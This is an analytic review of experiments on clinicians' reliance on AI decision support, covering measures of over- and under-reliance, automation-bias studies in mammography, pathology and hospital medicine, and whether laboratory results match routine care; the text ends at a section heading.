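# Do laboratory studies of clinicians using AI predict what happens in routine care?

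## What do laboratory studies of clinicians and AI measure?

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians advice, warnings or marked images but leaves the decision to them. Older systems apply rules that people wrote by hand, such as one that triggers an alarm when two drugs should not be taken together. Systems built on artificial intelligence (AI) learn patterns from data; some outline suspicious areas on mammograms, and others estimate a patient's risk of cancer. A tool's benefit depends on its accuracy and on what the clinician does with its output. Clinicians sometimes follow wrong advice, which researchers call over-reliance or automation bias, and sometimes reject correct advice, which is called under-reliance.

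Most of the evidence on how clinicians behave when using AI comes from laboratory studies, meaning experiments in which no decision affects a patient. These studies are useful because researchers know the right answer to every case, can show the same case to fifty doctors, and can plant errors in the AI's advice, which would be hard to justify with real patients. But doctors may not behave in these studies as they would at work. Transfer is the degree to which a laboratory result holds in routine care.

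### From written cases to routine use

Vignette studies, in which clinicians make decisions about written patient cases, are the furthest from routine care. In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022), general practitioners (GPs) read 23 descriptions of imaginary patients whose symptoms could point to bowel cancer. The GPs estimated each patient's risk, saw the estimate from QCancer, an existing risk calculator, and could then revise their own. The researchers limited the clinical details to factors that QCancer uses so that the two estimates would be comparable. This meant that GPs could not draw on knowledge about the patient that the calculator does not take into account, which is one of the better reasons they might have for overruling it.

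In a reader study, clinicians interpret a fixed set of real past images, with and without AI, away from live patients. Simulation studies recreate the activity around the decision, using a mannequin, a mock patient record or an actor. In an earlier study that Pálfi and colleagues describe, 15 GPs used a cancer-risk algorithm during consultations with actors, and the experienced GPs said they ignored it when it conflicted with their own judgement.

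In silent running, the software processes current patients' data in the hospital while staff work as usual without seeing its output. Researchers later compare its answers with what happened. This is a good test of the software on real data, but it doesn't measure clinicians' reliance on the software's advice because they never see it, even though the setting is closer to routine care.

In a pragmatic trial, clinicians see the AI's advice and their decisions affect patients. Researchers randomise patients, clinicians or whole clinics within ordinary care, with ordinary staff, and nobody has to use the tool. Routine use happens outside a trial, either after one has ended or where none took place. There is usually no control group, so researchers have to use records to compare periods before and after adoption, or sites with and without the tool.

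### One reader study, step by step

Suppose researchers want to know whether a program helps radiologists find breast cancer. They pick perhaps 240 past mammograms from an archive, half of them from women with cancer. This is called an enriched case set. In ordinary screening, fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer, so a random sample of that size would contain one or two cases, too few to draw any conclusion. Biopsy results confirm the cancers, and clear follow-up examinations confirm that the other women did not have cancer.

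Fifteen radiologists then read all 240 mammograms without help. For each one, they record whether they would recall the woman for more tests and rate on a numerical scale how suspicious the image looks. After a washout period of several weeks to let them forget the images, they read the same set in a new order with the program's marks on the screen. In a more careful version, half the radiologists start with the aided session so that practice does not favour either condition.

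Researchers compare the radiologists' accuracy in the two sessions. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the radiologist recalls, and specificity is the share of healthy women whom the radiologist does not recall. Many studies also report the area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen image with cancer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen healthy image. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. Researchers have to account for variation among radiologists as well as among cases because they want to generalize to other radiologists and other women.

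Laboratory studies measure the average difference in accuracy between clinicians working with and without AI. This difference is weaker evidence about reliance than it looks, because a radiologist who reads the same film twice, weeks apart and without AI, will change some answers anyway. When an answer differs between the unaided and aided sessions, the AI may not be the reason.

### How to count reliance

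To measure how advice changes a decision, researchers have the clinician decide, see the advice and decide again in one sitting. Psychologists call this the judge-advisor system. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) based their measures on it in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. They distinguish reliance, which is observable behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. A doctor may distrust a program and still follow it in a given case.

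In a hypothetical example, a radiologist gives a yes-or-no answer on 100 films, sees the AI's answer for each, and then gives a final answer.

| First answer | AI advice | Films | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Wrong | Right | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Over-reliance concerns the ten films on which the radiologist was right and the AI was wrong:

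Over-reliance is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong AI advice in which the clinician changes to the AI's wrong answer. Three changes in 10 such cases give a rate of 30%.

Under-reliance is the mirror image, over the fifteen films on which the AI could have corrected a mistake:

Under-reliance is the proportion of cases with a wrong first answer and correct AI advice in which the clinician kept the wrong answer. Here, that was 6 of 15 cases, or 40%.

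Schemmer and colleagues exclude the other 75 films, on which the AI merely confirmed the radiologist's first answer, because nobody can tell whether the radiologist relied on the AI or on their own judgment in such cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) makes the same restriction in its general definition of reliance, the probability that the decision-maker chooses the AI's answer when the human and AI answers differ. Here that is 12 of 25, or 48%, so the radiologist looks evenly balanced between the AI's answers and their own. Many studies report simple agreement with the AI, which would be 87 of 100 here and would make the same radiologist look deferential.

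Papers also use the word "over-reliance" for different quantities. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used what they call the traditional view, which compares only the advice and the final answer. Under this view, every wrong final answer after wrong advice is over-reliance, including those for the five films that the radiologist would have got wrong anyway. Over-reliance in the example is then 8 of 15, or 53%, compared with 30% under the stricter definition. Under-reliance falls from 40% to 6 of 85, or about 7%. Comparing published percentages therefore requires checking their denominators first.

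A high rate of over-reliance is not always a sign of bad judgement, either. The radiologist in the table started with 80 films right and finished with 86. Accepting every piece of advice would have meant 100% over-reliance and a score of 85, which is still better than working alone. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if an AI's errors follow no pattern a person could detect, the best policy is to follow either the person or the AI, whichever is more accurate on average. Deciding case by case helps only when some of the errors are recognisable. In the example, perfect decisions would bring the score to 95, a gain of 15 films, but this radiologist gained only 6.

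For estimates on a scale, such as a risk or a dose, researchers use the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate).

A GP who first puts a patient's cancer risk at 10%, sees 4% from the calculator and settles on 7% has given the advice a weight of (7 − 10) ÷ (4 − 10) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the GP kept the first estimate, and 1 means that the GP adopted the calculator's. The GPs whom Pálfi and colleagues studied gave the calculator and themselves about equal weight on average. That is high compared with the wider literature. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets and found that people moved 37% of the way towards advice from a neutrally described source, and 48% when the description suggested high quality.

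The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is then zero. *Belief Revision and Delusions*, a study of how patients with schizophrenia take advice, excluded 2.33% of its answers for this reason. The index also doesn't measure whether the advice was correct, so a GP who moves halfway towards it scores 0.5 whether it was right or wrong.

These quantities can be measured only if doctors record an answer before seeing the AI's output. If one group sees the output from the start and another never sees it, researchers can only compare the two groups. They may find that doctors given wrong advice get fewer cases right than doctors given none, which is good evidence of harm. But they cannot tell how many doctors abandoned a right answer, and within a group, the answers that the AI's advice corrected and those it made wrong partly cancel out. Pragmatic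 trials and routine records nearly always have this limitation, because radiologists who already see the AI's marks do not record what they would have concluded without them. The most precise laboratory measures therefore seldom have a direct counterpart in the clinic, and tests of whether laboratory results hold in routine care usually have to rely on accuracy, detection rates or patient outcomes.

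### The shape of the literature

Researchers developed these measures largely outside medicine. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which used lay people or crowd workers for tasks such as judging hotel reviews and classifying birds.

The best overview of studies of clinicians using AI is a scoping review, which catalogues the kinds of study that exist on a subject. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) screened 5,850 articles published up to May 2025 and kept 45. Of these, 26 were surveys in which clinicians answered questions about cases, 17 took place in simulated laboratory settings, and two took place in real clinical environments. The case material was images or video in 29 studies, written vignettes in 12, and electrocardiograms in four. Twelve studies used no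 working AI, and the researchers wrote the advice themselves.

These studies measure accuracy most often. Thirty-three measured how well clinicians performed with the AI, while 18 measured how clinicians responded to the advice, mostly whether they agreed with it or switched their answer. Thirteen split their results by whether the advice was correct, but only two reported agreement with incorrect advice as a separate measure, which they called over-reliance or automation bias. One study found that clinicians performed better when they saw the AI's recommendation before making their own assessment than when they saw it afterwards. This raises a concern about the judge-advisor method, because it suggests that asking clinicians for a first answer can change how they perform with the AI.

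The figure of two in 45 supports only the claim that researchers have hardly ever studied why clinicians accept or reject advice in settings where patients are present. Jackson and colleagues admitted only studies that tested a further factor, such as expertise or explanations, so trials that simply compared care with and without AI did not qualify. Dozens of randomised trials have tested AI in clinical care. The review also required at least 30 decision-makers, which ruled out 222 articles, so it omits reader studies with ten or fifteen radiologists, like the one above.

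### What reliance leaves out

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, object to the measures of trust, reliance, acceptance and performance, which they group under the acronym TRAP. They argue that all four rest on the assumption that a person either accepts or rejects the AI's output and that the AI's task is the person's whole task. Clinical work often doesn't fit this assumption. A doctor may follow one part of a treatment recommendation and leave the rest. A wrong AI diagnosis may be scored as misleading the doctor even though it prompts a test or an early follow-up that helps the patient. Doctors may also use an AI's explanation to justify a decision to colleagues, which accuracy scores don't measure.

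By the same argument, an experiment can also overstate a tool's usefulness. A prediction that doctors take seriously in an experiment may be useless in a hospital if it appears after they have entered the order. Sivaraman and colleagues conclude that results for a tool in one role, such as giving a second opinion, should not be expected to carry over to another, such as a bedside alert, even when both studies used the same measures.

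The position paper relies on chosen examples, several from the group's own work. It does not count how often a tool proved valuable in ways that reliance measures missed. The extra test after a wrong diagnosis could just as easily harm the patient, and unless researchers define value in advance, they will find some in almost any tool. The authors would still use trust and reliance measures where they fit, and would make experiments more realistic, for example by having radiologists write a free-text diagnosis as they would for a real patient. Their narrower point about roles is persuasive, and it means that researchers should compare a laboratory result with a deployment in which the AI does the same job.

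### Four things that might transfer

Even then, whether the direction of an effect transfers and whether its size transfers are separate questions. AI that helped in the laboratory may also help in the clinic, but by quite a different amount. Suppose the invented radiologist keeps the same 30% rate of over-reliance at work, but films on which the radiologist is right and the AI wrong make up 1 in 100 there instead of 10 in 100. Harmful switches fall from 3 per 100 films to 3 per 1,000, although the radiologist's behaviour has not changed.

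A laboratory study may rank AI programs correctly even if it misjudges the size of their benefits. An enriched case set, for example, may exaggerate the benefits of two programs but still show a hospital which one works better with its radiologists. A study may also rank clinicians correctly, if those who follow wrong advice most readily in an experiment also do so at work. Checking either ranking requires observing the same programs or clinicians in both the laboratory and routine care.

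Duration is the hardest of the four to study in a laboratory, because an experiment that lasts an afternoon provides almost no information about the following year. Over time, clinicians learn where a tool fails or stop looking for its failures. Of the 45 studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues, only one followed clinicians' use of AI over time, and its intervention lasted two weeks.

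## What have the laboratory studies found, and do they agree across specialties?

In most experiments that give clinicians wrong AI advice, they make worse decisions. The reported effect ranges from 7% of decisions made worse to a fall of 60 percentage points in accuracy. Much of that range comes from differences in how researchers measured the effect and what they asked clinicians to do.

### Two experiments from 2023

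*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of automation bias from a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. They saw a suggested grade beside each image and believed it came from a new AI product, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

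Inexperienced radiologists chose the right grade for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These effects are very large, but, as *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* notes, the starting figures of around 80% describe accuracy under correct advice, not what radiologists achieve alone. The fall therefore combines the gain from correct suggestions with the loss from wrong ones. If the inexperienced radiologists would have scored 60% with no suggestion, correct advice raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong advice lowered it by about 40.

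The other experiment did measure unaided performance. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* in the medical journal JAMA in December 2023. They gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure and asked whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was the cause. Each clinician saw AI predictions for six of the patients, three from an ordinary model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over.

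Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased model lowered it by 11.3. Half the clinicians also saw an explanation, which highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had driven the prediction. With explanations, the biased model still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, and the difference from 11.3 could easily be due to chance. The explanations should have exposed the biased model, because the areas they highlighted often had nothing to do with the disease.

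### Missed cancers and false alarms

Neither experiment separated the two errors an image-reading program can make, missing disease and marking healthy tissue. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) did so in *Automation bias in action*, which tested ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 mammograms alone, and again six weeks later with Lunit, a commercial program that marks any region scoring at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion. Cameras tracked their eyes in both rounds. The errors were the program's own, but the researchers chose the cases to include many of them. The program was wrong on 28 of the 60, missing 14 cancers and marking something in 14 healthy women.

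For the 14 cancers the program missed, the readers' median sensitivity dropped from 71% to 39%, so a typical reader found ten alone and five or six with the program. For the 14 healthy women the program wrongly marked, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so a typical reader correctly cleared three alone and five or six with the program. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, concludes that false marks pose comparatively little risk and that a "clean" AI read may be the most dangerous situation for a radiologist.

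The evidence for the first half of that contrast is weaker. Unaided, the readers would have recalled 11 of those 14 healthy women, so false marks could have added few wrong recalls. In both results, readers also recalled fewer women in the second round. A general drift towards fewer recalls would lower sensitivity and raise specificity even without automation bias, and the design can't rule this out because every reader did the unaided round first.

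The eye-tracking data count against a purely general drift. According to the study's lead author, quoted by Hall, readers' eye movements changed only when the program was wrong. Readers made fewer fixations per second on the cancers it missed (0.44 against 0.47) and slightly shorter fixations on the cases it falsely marked. But the 6% fall in fixation rate seems small compared with the fall of almost half in the number of cancers found. Readers may have looked at many of these cancers and, with no mark on the screen, dismissed them.

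*Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a radiology news report from AuntMinnie, gives an example that suggests why false marks may have helped. In one healthy woman, the program marked three regions, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers had wanted to recall her when reading alone, but only two did when they saw the marks. The low scores may have reassured them. If so, the result may not hold for programs that circle a region without showing a score.

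Other mammography experiments support parts of this. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, which also used a set heavily enriched with cancers, AI support lowered radiologists' sensitivity by 7% and raised their specificity by 28%. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, and had a higher area under the curve with AI than without. Radiologists' overall performance can improve in this way even if they do much worse on the minority of cancers that the program misses.

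False alarms did mislead some readers of brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked 20 scans for aneurysms, bulges in an artery wall that can burst. The AI had marked something harmless on ten of the scans. The three inexperienced readers rated these ten as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for the three moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for the three very experienced ones. With groups this small, one unusually stubborn or suggestible reader could have changed the results. Still, they raise the possibility that Taib and colleagues found false marks harmless because they tested only experienced readers.

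### An estimate with a threshold

Pathologists often have to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample, because genetic tests become unreliable when there are too few. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people who do this work, 25 of them pathologists, to make the estimate for 20 images. They worked first without AI and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, a ten-second countdown ran for half the images. The AI was a working model that was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

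An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the level that direct DNA sequencing requires. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, someone who had been right alone ended up on the wrong side, where the AI's estimate also fell. The study reports this as a 7% rate of automation bias, though some of the 38 would probably have crossed the 25% line on a second reading even without the AI. In another 29 estimates, correct advice turned a wrong answer into a right one, so switches to the AI's side were wrong slightly more often than they were right. Yet the average distance from the true percentage shrank, from 13.6 points to 11.7 without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

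Time pressure did not make harmful switches more common. There were 19 in 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 in 280 without it. The switched estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, and Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. But each average comes from only 19 cases that varied widely, and the difference was not tested for significance, so chance could easily explain it. They have better evidence that people rely more on the AI under time pressure. On a measure close to the weight of advice, reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 with the countdown (p = 0.017). The average across both conditions, 0.51, is close to the weight that GPs gave the cancer calculator in the experiment by Pálfi and colleagues, though results from two specialties are rarely this similar.

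### Treatment decisions in hospital

One way to limit any harm from wrong predictions is to hide those that are likely to be wrong, which computer scientists call selective prediction. Simulations of it generally assume that clinicians who are shown no prediction decide as they would have without the AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They again studied respiratory failure, this time focusing on treatment.

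Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For three of the six, the AI made at least one potentially harmful prediction. One group of clinicians saw every prediction. For the other group, the program withheld the wrong predictions and displayed a message saying that it deferred to the clinician. Before starting, the second group had to tick a box confirming that a withheld prediction did not mean the patient lacked the condition. The results below cover only the decisions where the AI was wrong or the program withheld its prediction.

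| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions solved the problem of unneeded treatment but did not reduce missed treatment. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians took a blank as a "no" despite the box they had ticked, or that the conditions the AI did mention drew attention away from the others. This closely resembles what happened with the mammograms, except that there the absence of a mark meant the program had found nothing suspicious. A blank here did not mean that, and clinicians still missed more.

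The remedy would probably work less well in a hospital. The researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, including a few correct ones to make the filter imperfect, whereas a real filter would have to work without those diagnoses. The patients assessed without AI also always came first, so fatigue or practice could have affected the comparison.

One hospital experiment reported little harm from wrong AI advice about when patients on intravenous antibiotics could safely change to tablets. For *The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing*, Bolton, Wilson and colleagues (2025) recruited 42 clinicians from 23 UK hospitals, including consultants, trainees and pharmacists, who decided about written cases with and without an AI recommendation. CAMO-Net's *How AI decision support influences antibiotic prescribing*,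 the research network's own summary, reports that most decisions were similar in both conditions and that clinicians recognised and ignored incorrect recommendations. However, they were significantly more likely to follow advice not to switch. Interviews with the same clinicians described a culture of caution around these decisions, so they may have felt reassured by advice that matched what they already preferred.

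CAMO-Net presents this as a challenge to fears of automation bias. It is a counterexample, but a study of 42 people can miss a moderate effect. The type of decision may also have protected the clinicians. They regularly consider switching patients to tablets and have settled habits about it, whereas with an unfamiliar X-ray or a tissue sample near a threshold, they have less basis for questioning the AI. Infectious disease decisions also often have no agreed right answer, as Bolton and colleagues point out, which makes it harder to say what counts as wrong advice.

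### Learning from what happens to patients

None of the experiments so far told doctors how their patients fared, as they would learn in practice. Doctors who see the results of following bad advice might stop following it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians recruited online. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one at a time. An AI had classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician chose whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless because both groups responded identically.

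In the first experiment, which had 105 participants, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whether or not the AI had labelled them "highly sensitive" to the drug. Physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They later rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100, averaging 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct answer for both was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates, so physicians overrated the drug for the "highly sensitive" patients and were about right for the others.

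The AI's label could seem correct because physicians treated more of the patients it marked "highly sensitive". A physician who treated 27 of those 30 patients and 17 of the 30 others, roughly the average, would see 19 or 20 recoveries in the first group and 14 or 15 in the second, which appears to confirm the AI. The physician would have to compare only the treated patients to notice that 70% of them recovered in each group.

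In the second experiment, with 118 new participants, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Total recoveries no longer favoured either group, but physicians still treated 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct rating for both was zero. Because they left so few "highly sensitive" patients untreated, typically six or seven, they had little chance to see how often such patients recovered without the drug.

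It is less clear how much of this is about AI, because neither experiment had a group that saw the same labels from a human source or a group that saw no labels. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2025 with members of the public and a classification that they did not attribute to AI. They also concede that deferring to a classification may be sensible when a doctor knows nothing about the disease or the drug. That justifies the decision to treat, but it is a weaker justification for the effectiveness ratings, which physicians gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

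### Trust in different clinical situations

Clinicians might rely on the same tool more in some decisions than in others. In the preprint *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 420 US family and internal medicine physicians between May 2023 and January 2024. They used a sequential multiple-assignment randomised trial (SMART), which randomises each participant several times during one scenario. Physicians read about a tool called MedAssist that advised either on prescribing an antidepressant or on referring a patient for an assessment of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The description was either five or ten sentences long, and the longer version added where and on what data the developers had trained the tool and how accurate it was. Finally, the tool either recommended treatment or did not.

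The extra information did not significantly change physicians' confidence or how effective they thought the tool was. Physicians given the prescribing scenario had less trust in the tool's consistency and said they relied more on their own examination, but these differences were only about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and came from exploratory analyses. Physicians who had used AI before felt more strongly that the tool had improved their confidence and their care.

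The study asked physicians about their attitudes but did not test whether they would follow a wrong recommendation. Only about 4% of those invited took part, and physicians enthusiastic about AI may have been more likely to respond. The finding on prescribing fits the idea that doctors are more reluctant to let AI influence riskier decisions. But in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, wrong predictions still swayed clinicians who were choosing antibiotics, diuretics and steroids for seriously ill patients.

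### Comparing the results

| Specialty and study | Participants and cases | Wrong advice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography: Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists, 50 mammograms | 12 of the last 40 | Right grade chosen for 80–82% with correct advice, 20–46% with wrong advice |
| Mammography: Taib and colleagues | 10 readers, 60 mammograms | 28 of 60 | Sensitivity 71% to 39% on missed cancers; specificity 21% to 39% on false marks |
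| Brain scans: *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* | 9 readers, 20 scans | 10 of 20, all false marks | "Unremarkable" ratings 63% to 23% for inexperienced readers, unchanged for very experienced |
| Pathology: Rosbach and colleagues | 28 participants, 20 images | Substantial errors on about half | 7% of all aided estimates went from right to wrong |
| Respiratory failure, diagnosis: the 2023 JAMA study | 457 clinicians, 6 aided cases each | Biased model in 3 of 6 | Accuracy down 11.3 points from 73% |
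| Respiratory failure, treatment: Jabbour and colleagues | 259 clinicians, 6 aided cases each | At least one prediction in 3 of 6 | Accuracy 62% to 50%, or 55% with predictions withheld |
| Antibiotics: Bolton and colleagues | 42 clinicians, written cases | Some recommendations | Wrong advice mostly ignored; advice not to switch followed more |
| Mixed specialties: Vinas and colleagues | 223 physicians, 60 fictitious patients each | Every label meaningless | Treated 89% against 56%, and 78% against 37%, according to label |
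| Primary care: Kim and colleagues | 420 physicians, one scenario each | Not tested | Slightly less trust when prescribing |

The 7% in pathology is a share of all aided estimates, including the many for which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the last column does not show that pathologists resist bad advice better than radiologists. If the AI had been on the wrong side of the threshold for four of the 20 images, for example, 112 estimates would have involved wrong advice, and the same 38 harmful switches would make a rate of 34%. The rate would be higher still without the people who were already wrong, whom the strict definition of over-reliance excludes. Rosbach and colleagues note that their figure matches the 6% to 11% in a 2012 review of older decision support systems, but the match depends on how often each system erred.

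In mammography, Taib and colleagues report losses only on cancers that the program missed, so their 32-point fall doesn't show how often such cancers arise. The fall is equivalent to losing 45% of the cancers that readers found alone. By the same measure, clinicians treating respiratory failure lost 19% of their correct decisions (12 of every 62) when the predictions were wrong. This calculation isn't possible for the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, because it used correct advice as the comparison.

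The studies would differ in other ways even if they used a common denominator. Choosing the exact grade on a scale with several steps is harder than deciding whether to recall a woman, and a radiologist who moves one step towards a wrong suggestion is marked wrong even though the patient might be treated the same way. The share of wrong advice ranges from about half in several of these experiments to 12 of 90 chest X-rays in Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, and doctors who often see errors may grow warier than those who rarely do. Expertise also differs, since the breast screening readers were specialists doing their usual task, while the physicians judging an invented drug had no prior knowledge of it.

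### Which patterns recur

The direction of the effect is the most consistent finding. Wrong advice worsened decisions in breast imaging, brain imaging, pathology and hospital medicine. This was true for radiologists, pathologists, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and for both real and simulated AI. The antibiotic experiment is the main exception. Studies also repeatedly found that advice of ordinary quality improved decisions, although the benefit was usually smaller than the harm in cases where the AI was wrong.

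Experience generally reduces the harm without removing it. This was true in mammography, and pathologists with more years in the field tended to rely less on the AI. In the selective-prediction experiment, wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 10 points among physicians and by 18 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have shorter training. However, seniority protects poorly against an omission, as Taib and colleagues' readers showed. Seniority is also different from familiarity with AI. When the program withheld a prediction, the rate of missed treatments rose only 2 points above its usual level among clinicians who had used decision support before, compared with 13 points among those who had not. That comparison is exploratory, and the clinicians who had used decision support were also older and more likely to be physicians.

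Which type of error does more harm seems to depend on the task. False alarms did not visibly harm the performance of experienced readers of breast images, but they misled inexperienced readers of brain scans. In respiratory failure, wrong predictions increased both missed and unneeded treatment, and unneeded treatment increased more. In both breast screening and respiratory failure, two very different settings, clinicians tended to do less when the AI flagged nothing. This tendency deserves more attention than it gets, because without a mark on the screen to question, clinicians have no prompt to doubt the AI.

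Studies disagree about whether explanations help. Explanations made no reliable difference in the 2023 JAMA study. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which heatmaps cut biased decisions by junior readers from 41.7% to 20.0% of manipulated cases, though about one in six such cases still misled senior radiologists. Explanations may help clinicians who study them, but clinicians in the antibiotic experiment opened the available explanations in only 9% of cases.

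Clinicians' stated views of AI are a weak predictor of how they respond to it. In Vinas and colleagues' first experiment, neither physicians' general attitudes to AI nor how reliable they thought this system was predicted how often they gave the drug. Surveys of trust such as Kim and colleagues' therefore can't replace experiments that deliberately put errors in the AI's output, and those experiments cover only part of medicine. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, for example, found no such experiments in which sonographers received wrong suggestions during live scanning, where the operator determines which images the AI reads.

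## How does the laboratory itself change what clinicians do?

To check whether being in an experiment changes clinicians' decisions, researchers can give them cases they have already judged at work. Two studies did this with mammograms and got opposite results.

In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), Gur and colleagues asked nine experienced radiologists to re-read screening mammograms they had reported in the clinic, mixed with others they had never seen. The researchers compared the recall decisions in the experiment with the clinical ones on the same images. On average, the radiologists performed better in the clinic (p = 0.035), and they differed less from one another there (p < 0.01).

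In *Screening Mammography*, Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) studied ten expert readers from the public screening programme in New South Wales, Australia. For each reader, they collected 200 examinations that the reader had reported in the previous five years. They aimed to include in each set ten cancers the reader had caught, ten the reader had missed but a colleague had caught, 20 false alarms and 160 correct all-clears. Each reader then judged their own set again without knowing what was in it.

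Soh and colleagues measured agreement between the clinic and test readings with Kendall's W, where 1 is perfect agreement. For five readers, agreement was 0.72 when they re-read the images in their usual reporting room and 0.73 when they did so in a laboratory built to resemble it. For the other five, who worked in the laboratory without the women's earlier mammograms, it was 0.69. A separate group of five read one set of images twice under identical conditions, and their agreement was 0.77, so much of the disagreement between clinic and test was ordinary inconsistency.

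Yet the readers tended to score higher in the test than they had in the clinic. On a measure similar to the area under the curve, scores were significantly higher in the test in four of the 15 comparisons and significantly lower in none. Median sensitivity was also higher, though not significantly.

### Why the two studies disagree

Soh and colleagues think the difference comes from the information available to the readers. In the 2008 study, radiologists had computer-aided detection (CAD), an older kind of software that marks suspicious areas, in the clinic but not in the laboratory. In an earlier study, readers had ultrasound and magnified views in the clinic but not in the test. Soh and colleagues kept the information the same in both settings, except for the earlier mammograms they removed on purpose. If they are right, the 2008 result mostly reflects the value of extra information. Shared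 software marks might also explain why the radiologists' results were more alike in the clinic.

The way the researchers chose the cases could explain the higher test scores in the Australian study. A set with ten cancers that the reader caught in the clinic and ten that the reader missed fixes clinical sensitivity at 50%, far below the usual level. Missed cancers were so scarce that five of the ten sets fell short of the planned number. A reader who overlooked some of those cancers through a momentary lapse would probably catch a few of them on a second reading anywhere. The group that provided the baseline read a set built from another reader's caught and missed cancers, and their median sensitivity was 70%. I would therefore expect scores to rise even if the laboratory had no effect.

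The room seems to matter little. Soh and colleagues found no significant difference between the reporting room and the laboratory. *Radiologist Self-training* also found no significant overall difference in performance between 325 readings of test sets at workshops and 237 at radiologists' own workplaces. The researchers did not assign the 335 radiologists to a location at random, but a large effect of the surroundings would probably still have shown up.

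A test can accurately measure a group's average performance but predict individual performance poorly. Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017), in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set*, compared 83 US radiologists' scores on sets of about 110 mammograms with their clinical records. Average sensitivity on the sets was 72–83%, almost the same as when radiologists had read those examinations in practice (73–83%). But the correlation between individual radiologists' test and clinical scores was close to zero on sets with 30 cancers. On sets with 15 cancers that were harder to spot, it was 0.46 for sensitivity and 0.24 for specificity.

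The correlation is weak partly because the radiologists in the main comparison of sensitivity had an average of only 26 cancers each in their clinical records. With so few cases, a radiologist whose true sensitivity was 87% could easily score anywhere from 74% to 100%, and noise of that size would weaken the correlation even if the test measured skill perfectly. Still, it is risky to use a single test set to predict which clinicians will perform badly at work.

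These studies show that average performance can be roughly the same in the laboratory as in the clinic, but none of them measured reliance on AI. Reliance could still change with the setting, because a laboratory differs from a clinic in several ways that affect how people treat advice.

### Rare disease

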